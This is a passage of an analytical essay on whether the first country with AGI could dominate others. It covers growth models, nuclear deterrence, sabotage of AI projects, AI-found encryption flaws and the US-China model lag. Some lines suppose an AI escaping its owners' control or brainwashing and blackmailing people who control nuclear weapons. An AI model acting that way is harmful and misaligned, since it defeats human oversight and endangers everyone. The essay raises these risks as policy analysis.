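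Davidson also considers the effect of countries claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever collected the rest could have far more energy than everyone on the ground. If each country claimed a share of space equal to its share of world output, no country's share would rise, but a temporary lead could become permanent. Without such claims, a country with 90 percent of output might expect the others to catch up once technology stopped improving. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60 percent could take nearly all the resources in space. Unless it could, the argument explains only how a country that had already outgrown the world might stay ahead.

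### Why most economists expect slower growth

Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much. They base this partly on history. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, summarises an article in that journal by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who points out that American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Electricity, antibiotics and the internet all arrived in that time without changing the long-run rate. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner's productivity has not risen in proportion.

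Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that most work is a chain of tasks, and that the slowest task limits the whole chain. In his example, a computer can invert a matrix, a laborious calculation, almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Economists call these slow tasks bottlenecks or weak links.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out how much weak links matter. They imagine that machines become infinitely productive at some tasks while everything else stays the same. Total output then rises to the following multiple of its old level:

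- (1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ* / (1 − *σ*))

Here *s* is the share of the economy's income that went to the automated tasks, and *σ* measures how easily more of one task can make up for too little of another. When *σ* is close to zero, extra output from the automated tasks is nearly useless without more from the other tasks. When *σ* reaches 1, infinite productivity at a single task makes total output infinite.

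Jones and Tonetti set *σ* at 0.3. If AI did all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the American economy, and did it infinitely well, output would rise by only 19 percent (their paper rounds this to 18). Perfect automation of 95 percent of the economy would multiply output by about 3.6. But these results are very sensitive to *σ*. At 0.5, automating all cognitive work would raise output by 50 percent, and at 0.75 output would more than triple. The calculation also assumes that displaced workers stay idle, when many of them would presumably move to the jobs that AI could not do and make those less of a bottleneck.

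In a fuller version of the model, new ideas lead to more automation, which leads to more new ideas. If machines keep improving as they have in American business generally, growth reaches just 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and incomes become infinite shortly before 2060, provided that every task can eventually be automated. If even 3 percent of tasks always need a person, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 percent a year.

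Jones and Davidson both think that growth would explode if machines could do everything, and Davidson assumes in his equation that they can. In their review of the theory, Trammell and Korinek also find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, but that automating research alone might not. Jones and Davidson disagree mainly about how long it would take to automate the last few tasks.

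Davidson, Halperin and colleagues have since given a more formal answer in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). They add two feedback loops: advances in one field of research help the others, and higher output pays for more research. In their simple simulation, output becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and only 5 percent of the work in other fields. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough, which the sceptics doubt.

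Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* projects similarly dramatic growth, above 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of economically useful tasks. This doesn't contradict Jones and Tonetti's figure of 19 percent for a third of the economy, because theirs is a one-time gain, while Epoch AI's is a yearly rate during ongoing automation.

### What economists forecast

Economists have forecast modest growth even when told to assume very capable AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters with good records and the public. The median person in every group expected the American economy to grow 2.5 percent a year. The survey then asked them to suppose that by 2030 AI could outdo people at most mental and physical tasks, as cheaply and reliably as people do them now. Economists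 still forecast growth of only 3.5 percent a year by 2050. Most of the disagreement was about how very capable AI would affect the economy, so news of faster progress in AI will not necessarily bring forecasts closer together.

The economists Moll and Imas wrote *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) in September, after OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. They believe an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening, but they consider annual growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They find 4 to 5 percent more reasonable, which would double incomes in about 15 years. Growth of 16.6 percent would raise incomes tenfold in the same time.

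Moll and Imas accept that an ordinary textbook model can produce explosive growth, but they object that too many things have to go right at once. Automation must be quick and reach the whole economy, and AI must automate research as well. People must keep spending heavily on what machines make, and not shift their money to human company, land and other things that machines can't make more of. People must also have the income to buy the output, and firms must invest to produce it. Cyberattacks using AI must not destroy much of the gain. Moll and Imas have bet that American growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033, a much safer bet than one with a 10 percent threshold.

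Forecasts for the next few years also differ widely. According to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, two influential 2024 papers used the same formula but reached very different answers because their assumptions differed. Karger and colleagues report that Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expected 0.5 to 1.3 points.

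In September 2026, Anthropic's economists published modest, substantial and extreme scenarios for the United States in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that AI does 4 percent of the economy's tasks in the modest scenario, 12 percent in the substantial one and nearly a third in the extreme one. By 2030 the economy is 1.6, 8.3 or 32 percent larger, respectively, than it would have been without AI. In the extreme scenario, the economy grows 15 percent a year, according to Mathrubhumi, and unemployment is nearly 12 percent.

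None of this has shown up in the American economy yet. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a study by Federal Reserve staff, finds that AI's effect on total productivity has been small so far. Productivity has grown faster in recent years, but most of the improvement began before generative AI spread. This is weak evidence about AGI, since most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

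### How much growth would it take?

These estimates cover growth in one country and do not directly measure its share of the world economy. The table shows the most favourable case for the leader, in which the United States gets the whole gain and other countries get none.

| Source of the gain | American output, relative to the rest of the world | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 times today's | 25% |
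| Korinek and colleagues: substantial scenario, 2030 | 1.08 times | 27% |
| Jones and Tonetti: all cognitive work automated | 1.19 times | 28% |
| Korinek and colleagues: extreme scenario, 2030 | 1.32 times | 31% |
| Forethought: a rise like Britain's from 1500 to 1900 | 8 times | 73% |

To produce more than half of the world's output, the United States would have to more than triple its output relative to everyone else's. If it grew by 15 percent a year while the rest of the world grew by 3 percent, that would take about ten years. If it grew by 4.5 percent, in the middle of Moll and Imas' range, it would take about 76 years. Even in the faster case, the United States would have to spend most of a decade preventing China, whose models are only months behind, from using AGI to grow.

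## Could AGI undo nuclear deterrence?

Even a country that produced most of the world's output might not be able to conquer a poor one that had nuclear weapons. James Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, gives the example of North Korea, which has a tiny economy and about 7 percent as many people as the United States. Before 1945 such a country could not have held off a determined great power without help from another great power, but today anyone who invaded North Korea would risk losing whole cities. Fearon adds that America's thousands of extra warheads have neither made an invasion possible nor led the Kim family to stop building weapons.

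As the strategist Thomas Schelling observed in the 1960s, nuclear weapons let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first beating its army. Deterrence depends on whether enough of these weapons would survive a surprise attack to hit back, which strategists call a second-strike capability. A state that has one doesn't need to match its rival's wealth or drones to deter it. Whether the first country with AGI could dominate the others by force therefore depends largely on whether AGI could take away their second-strike capability.

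Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and they would not risk nuclear war over every dispute. Fearon compares past great-power wars to wrestling matches, in which size and strength count, and crises between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. The side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. Nuclear deterrence therefore protects a government fighting for its survival much better than one fighting over a distant border. Fearon accepts that the first country to use AGI on the battlefield might take land from a state without nuclear weapons, or marginal territory from a state that has them. He also worries that China could use better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

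### Three ways to disarm a nuclear power

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, think AI might go further. Their paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its adversaries in most matters but leave their nuclear deterrents intact, from a "strategic monopoly", which would leave them at its mercy. Only a monopoly would give a state Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage over nuclear powers. To get a monopoly, the state would have to destroy its rival's weapons before launch, stop them in flight, or prevent anyone from giving the order to launch.

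An attacker has to find nuclear weapons before it can destroy them. Silos don't move, so the larger nuclear powers also put missiles on submarines and on trucks that can hide. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine AI that could pinpoint every mobile launcher and make the ocean "transparent" by revealing where the submarines are.

The United States has worked on stopping missiles in flight since the 1950s. By 2023, its interceptors for long-range missiles had hit their targets in just over half of their tests, which engineers had scripted in advance. A cyberattack on command systems might make interceptors unnecessary. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that autonomous weapons could strike those systems and the nuclear weapons themselves unusually quickly.

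An attacker could combine these methods. Suppose its rival has 600 warheads, roughly China's number in 2025. A first strike that destroyed 95 percent of them would leave 30, and a missile defence that stopped 90 percent of those would let three through. A defence that could not stop a full attack might therefore be very useful after a first strike.

### Why Fearon thinks they would fail

Fearon begins with how many things would have to go right at almost the same moment. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an attacker has to destroy 200 submarines, trucks, bombers and storage sites, and has a 99 percent chance of destroying each. If those chances are independent, it has only about a 13 percent chance of destroying all 200. At 99.9 percent each, that rises to 82 percent, which still leaves nearly a one-in-five chance of retaliation. A weakness shared by many of the weapons would improve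 the attacker's odds, but a shared fault in the attacker's own sensors or missiles would sharply reduce them.

Nobody could rehearse such an attack. Engineers can improve an air traffic system because it runs every day and they learn from its failures, whereas a first strike happens once, against an enemy who is trying to mislead the attacker. AGI could run better simulations, but they would depend on assumptions about the enemy that no one could check. A leader might therefore have no good reason to trust a plan, even if it would work.

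The defender also has many fairly cheap ways to make the attacker's task harder. It can build decoys and choose routes and hiding places at random, and no intelligence, however great, can predict a random choice it has no information about. It can disconnect command systems from outside networks and send orders using printed tables of random codes. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whose work Fearon draws on, argues that combining the data from all the sensors might be too large a calculation for any possible computer, and decoys would make it larger.

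Fearon thinks missile defence would be harder still, because missiles can change course in flight and nuclear weapons can be delivered by other means. Worries about American missile defence seem to have helped persuade Russia to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop. Fearon expects the effects of cyberattacks to be mostly temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the other side repaired its systems.

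The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 supports his view that leaders want near-certainty. Robert McNamara, then the US defence secretary, later said that the United States had about 5,000 strategic warheads to the Soviet Union's 300 or so, but that he and President Kennedy never considered a first strike, because tens of Soviet weapons would have survived it.

### What his argument leaves open

Most of Fearon's countermeasures take time. A new class of submarine takes a decade or more to design and build, and he concedes that the speed of any response would depend on politics and organisation. If AI compressed decades of weapons research into a few years, a defender might know what it needed but not have built it yet. The attacker would face delays too, since it would have to fill the oceans with sensors or build thousands of interceptors. Cyberattack is the exception, because software needs no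 new factories. AGI could probably outpace defences most easily this way, which makes it urgent to isolate command systems.

The argument also fits large arsenals better than small ones. Britain and France each usually have only one or two missile submarines at sea, and finding one submarine is much easier than finding ten. North Korea, Fearon's own example, has perhaps 50 warheads. AGI might therefore leave some of the smaller nuclear powers unable to retaliate while the United States, Russia and China still could. Britain at least has a safeguard that no hacker can reach, because each of its missile submarines carries a sealed, handwritten letter from the prime minister with orders in case the government has been destroyed.

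AGI could also produce capabilities that nobody has thought of. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "unknown unknowns" and describe superintelligence as a way to speed up all military invention. Fearon replies that people can't sensibly discuss policy if they may imagine any power at all for AGI. He is right, but the difficulty of discussing unforeseen capabilities doesn't make them less likely. He admits that he has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control nuclear weapons.

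His case is persuasive about a confident, planned attack on a large nuclear power, but less reassuring about a crisis. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if finding and destroying weapons becomes easier, every nuclear state has to fear losing its own. It may then put its forces on higher alert and react to ambiguous warnings. Even the impression that a rival could disarm it might have the same effect. Fearon largely agrees, and thinks mutual fear in an intense crisis is more likely to start a nuclear war than a calculated decision to strike first.

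### How a false belief could start a war

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that peace depends on what leaders expect AGI to do, regardless of what it can actually do. If China's leaders believed that American AGI would soon make their missiles useless, they might attack data centres, chip factories or researchers while they still could. Strategists call this a preventive attack, and the belief behind it can easily be wrong. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 largely because of weapons programmes that Iraq no longer had.

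Leaders often consider preventive attacks and decide against them. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Mueller adds that China might see no point in attacking American AI projects, because it could let the Americans go first, steal or copy what they built, and try to make better use of it. China might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI owned by a private company.

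Mueller divides the ways of averting an attack into three types. The first, denial, means making an attack unlikely to succeed. A country can guard its data centres, hide the important ones, and spread the work over many sites so that losing one doesn't stop it. But it has to pay for these measures in advance, and the attacker can pick whatever remains unprotected. Denial also works badly against methods that risk little, because a hacker with almost nothing to lose can try an attack that will probably fail, while a general who might lose an army needs good odds.

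The second is punishment, or threatening to make the attacker suffer afterwards. The United States and China already have the forces to do this, and either would know who had launched a missile attack on it. But the victim of a small act of sabotage may not know who did it, and few people would believe a threat of nuclear war over a damaged computer. Threatening to damage the attacker's own AI projects in return may not be enough either. A country that is losing the race might be glad to see both sides' projects wrecked, since its own would be less valuable.

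The third is reassurance, which makes not attacking more attractive. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 partly because its leaders thought waiting would be worse, and Mueller can imagine Chinese leaders thinking the same if they expected a decisive defeat in AI. The United States might offer exchanges of technology or more openness about its plans. Such offers work best if the benefits keep arriving and would stop after an attack. They also have to overcome existing suspicions, and Beijing will pay more attention to Washington's actions than to its promises.

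No government can do all of these things fully at once. Sharing technology may calm a rival but also help it attack, and weapons that make punishment credible may look like preparations for war. Mueller therefore favours measures with few such drawbacks, like getting better at identifying attackers. He also advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. AI companies have an incentive to exaggerate, because large claims attract investment. Amodei's comparison of a nation three years behind to medieval swordsmen, for example, might alarm a rival.

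### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues want rival states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If a state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would disrupt its project, perhaps by secretly sabotaging the training of a model and in the extreme case by bombing data centres. They would act because the project might succeed and threaten their survival, or because its owners might lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. No state would dare to try, because it would expect this response.

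The paper argues that MAIM already describes the AI powers' position, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. It recommends keeping MAIM stable by making data centres more transparent to rivals, stating in advance how a conflict would escalate, and building data centres far from cities.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose, though. Nuclear retaliation responds to an attack, and it would destroy the attacker's country. Under MAIM, a state would have to strike first over something its rival might do later, and the rival would lose machines and time, a risk its government might think worth taking. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them and went on to enrich far more uranium than before.

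Rivals would also have to see the bid for dominance coming. Satellites can spot a large data centre, but they can't show whether it is used to train a superintelligence or to answer customers' questions. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that civilian and military AI look almost identical, and that inspectors who tried to separate them would learn commercial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe still expect other countries to notice breakthroughs, because companies advertise their progress. That expectation is reasonable for models on sale, but not for one that a laboratory keeps for its own research.

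Even if states could fully observe their rivals' AI work, they would still need to agree on what justifies an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in AI progress would give the leader a decisive advantage over a rival one step behind. The danger might come from a long series of steps, none of which alone seems worth a war. Mueller points out that rivals can learn from a precise red line how far they can safely go, but can more easily misread a vague one. Leaders dislike binding themselves in advance, and American and Russian leaders have recently failed to carry out threats of this kind.

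Escalation is the most serious problem. A state might sabotage a rival's project secretly to avoid a war, but the rival may then mistake the damage for an accident and miss the warning. Bombing a data centre would send a clear message, but it would be an armed attack on a nuclear power. Mueller thinks some sabotage would be too minor to provoke a nuclear response, but neither side can be sure where that threshold lies. The American AI industry is also too large and spread out for a few small strikes to cripple it, so an attacker seeking a lasting effect would have to do something much more dangerous.

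If Fearon is right, a state with a secure nuclear arsenal can survive its rival's AGI and has little reason to take such risks. MAIM makes most sense if he is wrong, or if leaders believe he is. It is more convincing as a warning about what frightened governments might do than as a system that would keep them from racing to build AGI.

### A real but temporary advantage in code-breaking

On 5 December 2026, the American companies Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had helped each of them find mathematical flaws in some of the methods that keep internet traffic secure. This was close to the sudden breakthrough that strategists worry about. Software companies can't fix such flaws with an ordinary repair. AI had advanced quickly since July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature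 method, and on a deliberately weakened version of the standard cipher AES. Those attacks did not affect any system in use.

The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to reveal and when. The public found out on 2 December, when the NSA (America's code-breaking agency) and two other government offices said that the discoveries did not present an "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer methods (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

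Neither the companies nor the government named the algorithms. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the available clues. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256, a very common form of encryption, was "broken". But cryptographers use that word even for attacks too slow to be practical, so outsiders can't tell how useful the discovery is.

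If a government secretly had a practical attack on encryption, it could read its rivals' messages and perhaps forge the digital signatures that computers use to check where instructions come from. It could also read old messages it had stored, and the NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). Better encryption can't protect messages that have already been copied, so this part of the advantage would last. Britain gained a great deal from reading German messages in both world wars, but in the second it still needed years of fighting and two much larger allies to win.

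Other states can also close most of the gap. The newer American standards rely on different mathematics, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to them in the first half of 2027. Chinese banks and ministries can switch to safer methods too, and the American warning gave them a reason to hurry. Matthew Green, a cryptographer whom Willison (2026) quoted after the July findings, thought that unless AI also defeated all the new methods, there could be no better time for it to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already replacing its old ones.

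Code-breaking would not give a state a nuclear monopoly either. Intercepted messages might help it find some submarines or interfere with some orders, but the state would still have to destroy the weapons. The printed random codes that Fearon recommends don't depend on a hard mathematical problem, so an AI can't break them by solving one.

The United States might have kept its advantage for longer by saying nothing, but this would have left its own systems exposed. It may want more control next time. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the NSA was considering security clearances for such research and a "first look" at the findings, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused their work. The NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Soghoian thinks that telling American laboratories to stop would be unwise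 and ineffective. A first look would give Washington an advantage only until another laboratory, perhaps a Chinese one, found the same weakness.

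## Who is ahead, and are the United States and China racing for the same thing?

An American breakthrough is worth more to Washington the longer a Chinese laboratory takes to match it. Estimates of that delay from 2026 range from a couple of weeks to nine months, and much of the disagreement comes from how people measure it.

### How many months ahead is the United States?

Testers usually measure the lead by giving the same tasks to many models. They then find the first American model that did as well as the best Chinese one and count the months between their release dates.

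Epoch AI, a research group, and Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, each combine many tests into a single score. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used its own tests, some of them secret, to evaluate a model from the Chinese company Z.ai in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). AISI, CAISI's British counterpart, measures hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The shortest lag in the table comes from EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

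| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 | About 6 months |
| AISI | Both of those models, on hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
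| EconoTimes | Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026 | 93 days |

Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the lag between open and closed models is a rough guide to the American lead. The lag varies by task, and Clark (2026) notes in *Import AI 465* that AISI found a somewhat longer one for multi-step cyberattacks.

The choice of tests can matter more than anything else. On the tests that DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro was about as good as American models that were two months old. On CAISI's tests it was about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had settled on its tests before it saw the results, which included these scores out of 100:

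| Test | Task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Hard school mathematics | 100 | 97 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96 | 90 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in well-known software | 81 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles, mostly secret | 79 | 46 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language, secret | 78 | 44 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71 | 32 |

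Both models score so high on the first two tests that a large gap between them could hardly show up. The first three tests are also public, so a developer can practise for them or accidentally train a model on the answers.

CAISI combines its results with a method that psychologists devised for exams. The method estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty, then uses the difference to calculate the model's chance of success. Each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

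Several widely quoted figures give the gap as a percentage instead. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7 percent. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg analysts put it at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May. By October it was around 3 percent, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper. The average gap can be small simply because both countries' models solve most of the tasks, but the few tasks that only one country's models can solve may be the ones that matter.

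The loudest argument over who is ahead began on 16 July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Americans had taken comfort in estimates that they led by six to 12 months, but Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, wrote that China had caught up. Moonshot had published results on 35 tests. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 on 30 of them but its newer Fable 5 on only 12, according to the count in scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

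A week later the British and American governments published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. In another test, which required exploiting known flaws in part of the Chrome browser, the best American models gained full power to run their own code in 20 of 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none. Kimi K3 may have nearly caught up in ordinary programming, but it was far behind in hacking, which has obvious military uses.

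*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported in October that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' index. Two days later, Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of the index that based 60 percent of the score on private tests or hidden answers. The gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model widened from 3 points to 12.

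By early December the gap was 18 points, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on 47. In the commentary *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"), the AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) points out that the same Kimi model was fourth in the world on the old index and 12th on the new one. 祁 still considers the new tests fairer, because they involve long, realistic tasks. The rest of the change came about because American companies released stronger models between October and December and Moonshot did not.

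Most of these comparisons leave out models that the public cannot use. In April, Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners. On the Chrome test it scored 57, against 41 for GPT-5.5 and 21 for GLM-5.2, which came out two months later. A government with access to its companies' private models may therefore have a bigger advantage than the public figures suggest.

The American lead in released models is probably three to nine months, and it seems to be longer for work that takes many steps. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese models may lag by up to nine months, but even that is less than the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for.

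### Chips, electricity, people and money

The United States has a much larger lead in compute. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The estimate comes from Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who supports export controls. Anthropic also cites a study projecting that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightens those controls.

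Neither figure is the current ratio between the two countries. The first compares the yearly output of two companies. It omits the Nvidia chips that China already has, the ones its companies rent abroad, and the output of all other Chinese chipmakers. It also omits the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. The second depends on controls that Washington had not yet imposed. Segal's figures for May 2025 give a ratio of five to one. For the compute each country can use, a ratio between five and 11 to one is easier to defend than the 25 to one that "4 percent" might suggest.

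Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, gave Congress other figures in April. He said Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips this year, and another Chinese company, Cambricon, plans to deliver 500,000 (Chan, 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*). Each chip is well behind Nvidia's best. Huawei makes up for this by linking hundreds of chips into one system, which uses more electricity for the same work.

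China can supply the electricity that AI needs. In 2024 it generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours, more than twice as much as the United States, and added roughly 430 gigawatts of new capacity, while the United States added about 50. But China's laboratories cannot make full use of this cheap power if they cannot get enough chips.

The comparison of talent depends on whether one counts researchers by where they come from or where they work. Chan reports that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Many of them work for American employers. Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still there in 2025.

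American companies have far more capital than their Chinese rivals. Alibaba plans to spend over $53 billion on AI in three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, which averages about nine times Alibaba's annual figure for each company. Chinese start-ups are smaller still. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI, although investors raised its market value from $7 billion in January 2026 to $65 billion in July.

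China leads in manufacturing, which matters most for robots. Chan reports that the Chinese company Unitree built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Chinese makers of electric cars, phones and batteries already produce many of the parts these robots need. American companies lead in self-driving cars and in the AI that controls robots, but Chan thinks they may struggle to build as many robots.

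### Why is the gap so small?

The United States has several times as much compute as China and far more money, but it is not years ahead, partly because Chinese laboratories have had access to American chips. The US government restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later, but it has also loosened them. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a powerful older chip, to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the revenue.

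China also gets AI chips from smugglers, who brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, according to a 2025 estimate by the Center for a New American Security. The range is so wide because little is known about the trade.

Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres without importing any. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. The rule is too recent to explain the widening gap in the December scores.

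Distillation also lets a laboratory with few chips benefit from the work of one with many. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges. Chan reports that OpenAI and Google have documented similar campaigns and that the American companies now share information to prevent them. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reports that by July accusations of intellectual property theft had become a diplomatic quarrel, with new threats from the Trump administration.

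Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have stayed close through distillation and gaps in the export controls, as well as talent. Chan considers the distillation campaigns serious but thinks they can improve a model only so far, and he points to original Chinese research that American researchers respect. The headline of The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain Kimi K3's poor hacking results. This is plausible because American models often refuse to write working attacks for customers, so they provide few examples to copy.

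Chinese laboratories have also found ways to do more with each chip. Many of their models are "mixtures of experts", which use only part of the network for each piece of text. DeepSeek designed a model that concentrates on selected parts of a long document instead of comparing every word with every other, and Z.ai adopted the method. Moonshot trained one model to work with rough, four-bit numbers, which made it cheaper to run.

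The companies often publish such methods along with their open-weight models, so a laboratory that falls behind can start from a rival's work. This may be one reason China has so many strong developers. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American champions with a changing group of dozens in China. But American laboratories can read the same papers and apply the methods with far more chips.

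Qi (祁) thinks China's rapid catching up may be ending. American companies are making their models harder to copy, and they increasingly use AI to improve AI. If that work needs a lot of compute, the American lead in chips will matter more than it has so far.

### Do chip controls slow China down or make it self-sufficient?

People at Chinese companies say that the controls hurt. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave Chinese companies less than a 20 percent chance of overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years, partly because Alibaba had to use most of its compute to serve customers. Anthropic quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting restricted American chips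 "huge, really huge". These people might exaggerate because they would like the controls to end, but they also have a reason to play down a chip shortage, because they need to reassure investors.

Chan agrees that the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the short term, but he argues that they may speed up China's chip industry over a longer period. Before 2023 Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips, because its chips were better and Chinese companies could buy them. By 2025 Chinese suppliers had 41 percent. Huawei gained customers who had little choice, and those customers now help it improve its hardware and software. Beijing has also begun trying to make almost everything in the chip supply chain at home, an effort Chan compares to a Manhattan Project.

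Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls, through its Made in China 2025 strategy and a national investment fund, and that Chinese chipmakers are still far behind. Chan's account partly supports this, since he dates China's plan to lead the world in chips to 2014. He thinks the American measures made an existing ambition far more urgent.

The 41 percent share doesn't show that Chinese factories are making more chips, because the share would also rise if Washington kept Nvidia out of the market. Output is a better measure, and controls on chipmaking machines may affect it more than controls on chips do. Because China cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, its factories have to expose each fine layer several times with older ones, which ruins more chips and raises the cost of the rest. China also has trouble making enough of the fast memory that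 AI chips need.

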